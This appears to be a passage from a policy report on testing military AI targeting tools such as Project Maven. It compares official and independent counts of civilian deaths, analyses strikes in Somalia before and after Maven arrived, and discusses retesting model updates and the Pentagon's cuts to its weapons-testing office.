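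Civilian deaths are also an imperfect measure of a tool's mistakes, because a strike on a correctly identified command post may kill people next door and a strike on the wrong warehouse may kill nobody. An assessment should therefore record separately whether the identification was right and who was harmed.

Armed forces and outside monitors can reach very different counts of civilian deaths. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions killed between 91 and 167 civilians in 37 incidents, while the United States had confirmed five deaths. An evaluator who used the Airwars estimate would count 18 to 33 times as many civilian deaths as one who used the official figure.

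Part of the difference comes from the standard of proof. Airwars rates a claim "fair" if it finds two or more credible sources, often with photographs or biographical details, according to The Intercept (2020). US Africa Command (AFRICOM) accepts responsibility only if the evidence makes it more likely than not that an American strike caused the harm. Airwars' total therefore tends to include unclear cases that the official total leaves out.

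AFRICOM confirmed that it carried out strikes near Jamaame in southern Somalia on 14 and 15 November 2025, but found too little evidence to link them to the reported deaths of 10 to 12 civilians. It didn't say whether it had interviewed any witnesses, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 civilian deaths there from 16 to 18 November, but its figures cover both ground fighting and air strikes, so they don't show who was responsible for each death.

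Official totals can also depend on who is paying attention. The United States conceded about 3 per cent of Airwars' minimum estimate of 695 deaths in the battle for Deir Ezzor in Syria, but more than a third of the alleged casualties in Mosul. The military twice rejected reports of one strike in the Deir Ezzor campaign as not credible, and confirmed the harm only after widespread press coverage. Outsiders may also wait years to learn what an inquiry established. Pulitzer Center (2023) describes a Pentagon investigation that acknowledged the deaths of a woman and a child in a 2018 strike in Somalia. No outlet had published the investigation until 2023.

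Engineers who count every strike without a confirmed complaint as a success will overestimate the tool's accuracy, and may train the next version on the current one's mistakes. A better method is to choose, say, 100 strikes a year at random and investigate each one fully, with interviews where possible, whether or not anyone has complained. The resulting estimate would be imprecise but far less biased.

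### Maven in Somalia

Such poor outcome data makes it difficult to tell whether an AI tool has made strikes safer or more dangerous. Shabibi tried to do so for Somalia by comparing the two years before Maven reached Baledogle airbase in December 2017 with the two years after. Strikes attributed to the United States rose from 64 to 153, and Airwars' minimum count of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes in which Airwars recorded civilians killed or injured also rose, from about one in seven to more than one in five, according to Bot Mutiny.

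Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that were harmful also rose, from one in seven to one in five, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size because there were only about nine harmful strikes before and just over 30 after.

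In those years, the military loosened its targeting rules, which had required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, and moved approval down the chain of command, as the first chapter describes. It also used private contractors more extensively. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports on a separate investigation of 884 air operations that also linked civilian casualties to the rules for approving strikes. That investigation found that night attacks did the most harm, so a fair comparison would have to match strikes by time of day as well.

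Maven may still have contributed. Its purpose was to find more targets faster, so we would expect strikes to rise if it worked. Researchers can't separate Maven's effect from that of the new rules, because nobody outside the military knows which strikes used the software. If the Pentagon released that information for each strike, researchers could compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules. Otherwise, they could look for a region where the rules changed but the military didn't introduce Maven, and subtract its change in civilian harm from Somalia's.

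Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the Somali figures, which also don't show that Maven increased harm. The published analysis includes no reply from the Pentagon. Palantir called its technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" but gave no figures.

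A report to Congress describes a newer layer in Maven that shows the civilian surroundings of a target, and an AI assistant that the Pentagon says cut the time for validating such information by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified this, and that saving time is different from improving accuracy. Measuring accuracy would require comparing how many civilian sites, such as schools, were missed with and without the assistant.

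The Pentagon centre that developed the assistant shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025 and scrapped a records database, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The assistant may well be useful to the nine overworked people who remain, but they are poorly placed to check its answers.

### When to test again

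A test result applies to one version of the tool in one set of conditions. In Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven's accuracy at identifying objects was about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, it fell below 30 per cent (Military Times). Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, says the first models' accuracy sometimes fell below 10 per cent in new terrain.

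New versions can change just as much. NDTV reports that Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, marked something as a target in 6 per cent of its responses to Vals's satellite images, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92 per cent. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44 to 13 per cent. These figures measure how often the models marked a target, not how accurate they were.

Not every change requires the whole programme of tests.

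| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model, or new standing instructions for it | The model and the tool on the full set of cases, then a short exercise with staff |
| New theatre, season or sensor | The model on local cases with freshly checked answers |
| New data source | The tool with its data, including planted conflicts |
| New staff, or a much faster pace | People, with planted errors |
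| Live error rate above the agreed limit, or a serious incident | Everything, with the affected function switched off meanwhile |

When evaluators compare the old and new versions on the same cases, they should examine each case where the results differ, as well as the totals. A new model might correct 40 of the old one's mistakes and make 15 new ones, which is an improvement overall, but if 12 of the new mistakes involve clinics, the update shouldn't go live. The test cases have to stay secret from the supplier, and staff should replace some each year, because engineers who know the cases will tune the model to them, even unintentionally.

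Reports from users can reveal a fault between tests. If reviewers catch 95 of every 100 wrong recommendations, there are 19 near misses for each wrong strike, and each near miss is a chance to repair the tool before somebody dies. A near-miss report should give the case number, the software version, the fault and how someone noticed it. It should go within a day to an office that can warn every user and switch off the faulty function. After Minab, by contrast, commanders who were still ordering strikes reportedly couldn't read the investigators' findings. People will report more if the rules protect them from punishment for mistakes they disclose.

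### Who does the testing

In the United States, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees tests of whether weapon systems are ready for use. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. Fast Feed's *The Pentagon is gutting the team that tests AI and weapons systems* reports a cut from 94 people to 45, with one week to carry it out.

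One can defend the order as removing duplicate work, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that it did streamline some processes. But the audit also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. According to Legis1, the changes affected the oversight of 173 weapon programmes. A commentary in War on the Rocks says the office has dropped nearly 100 programmes from its list and hasn't adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. It concludes that no part of the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale required.

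Critics expect unsafe systems to reach the field as a result. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, judged from public test results that four commercial models the Pentagon was adopting would probably not meet the usual defence standards for critical work. According to Wilkins in *The Military’s AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warned that the rapid deployment of untested AI could cause "excessive civilian harm". These forecasts will be hard to confirm or refute because the data on outcomes are poor.

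Outside companies can fill part of the gap. Vals tested commercial models without needing anyone's permission, but it couldn't test Maven, Maven's classified data or its users. Testing those requires evaluators with security clearances who don't work for the supplier or for the command that wants the targets. They should choose the cases themselves, see the logs and send their results directly to the authority that set the pass marks. The supplier should still run its own tests to find faults early, but the decision to accept the tool should depend on cases the supplier has never seen.
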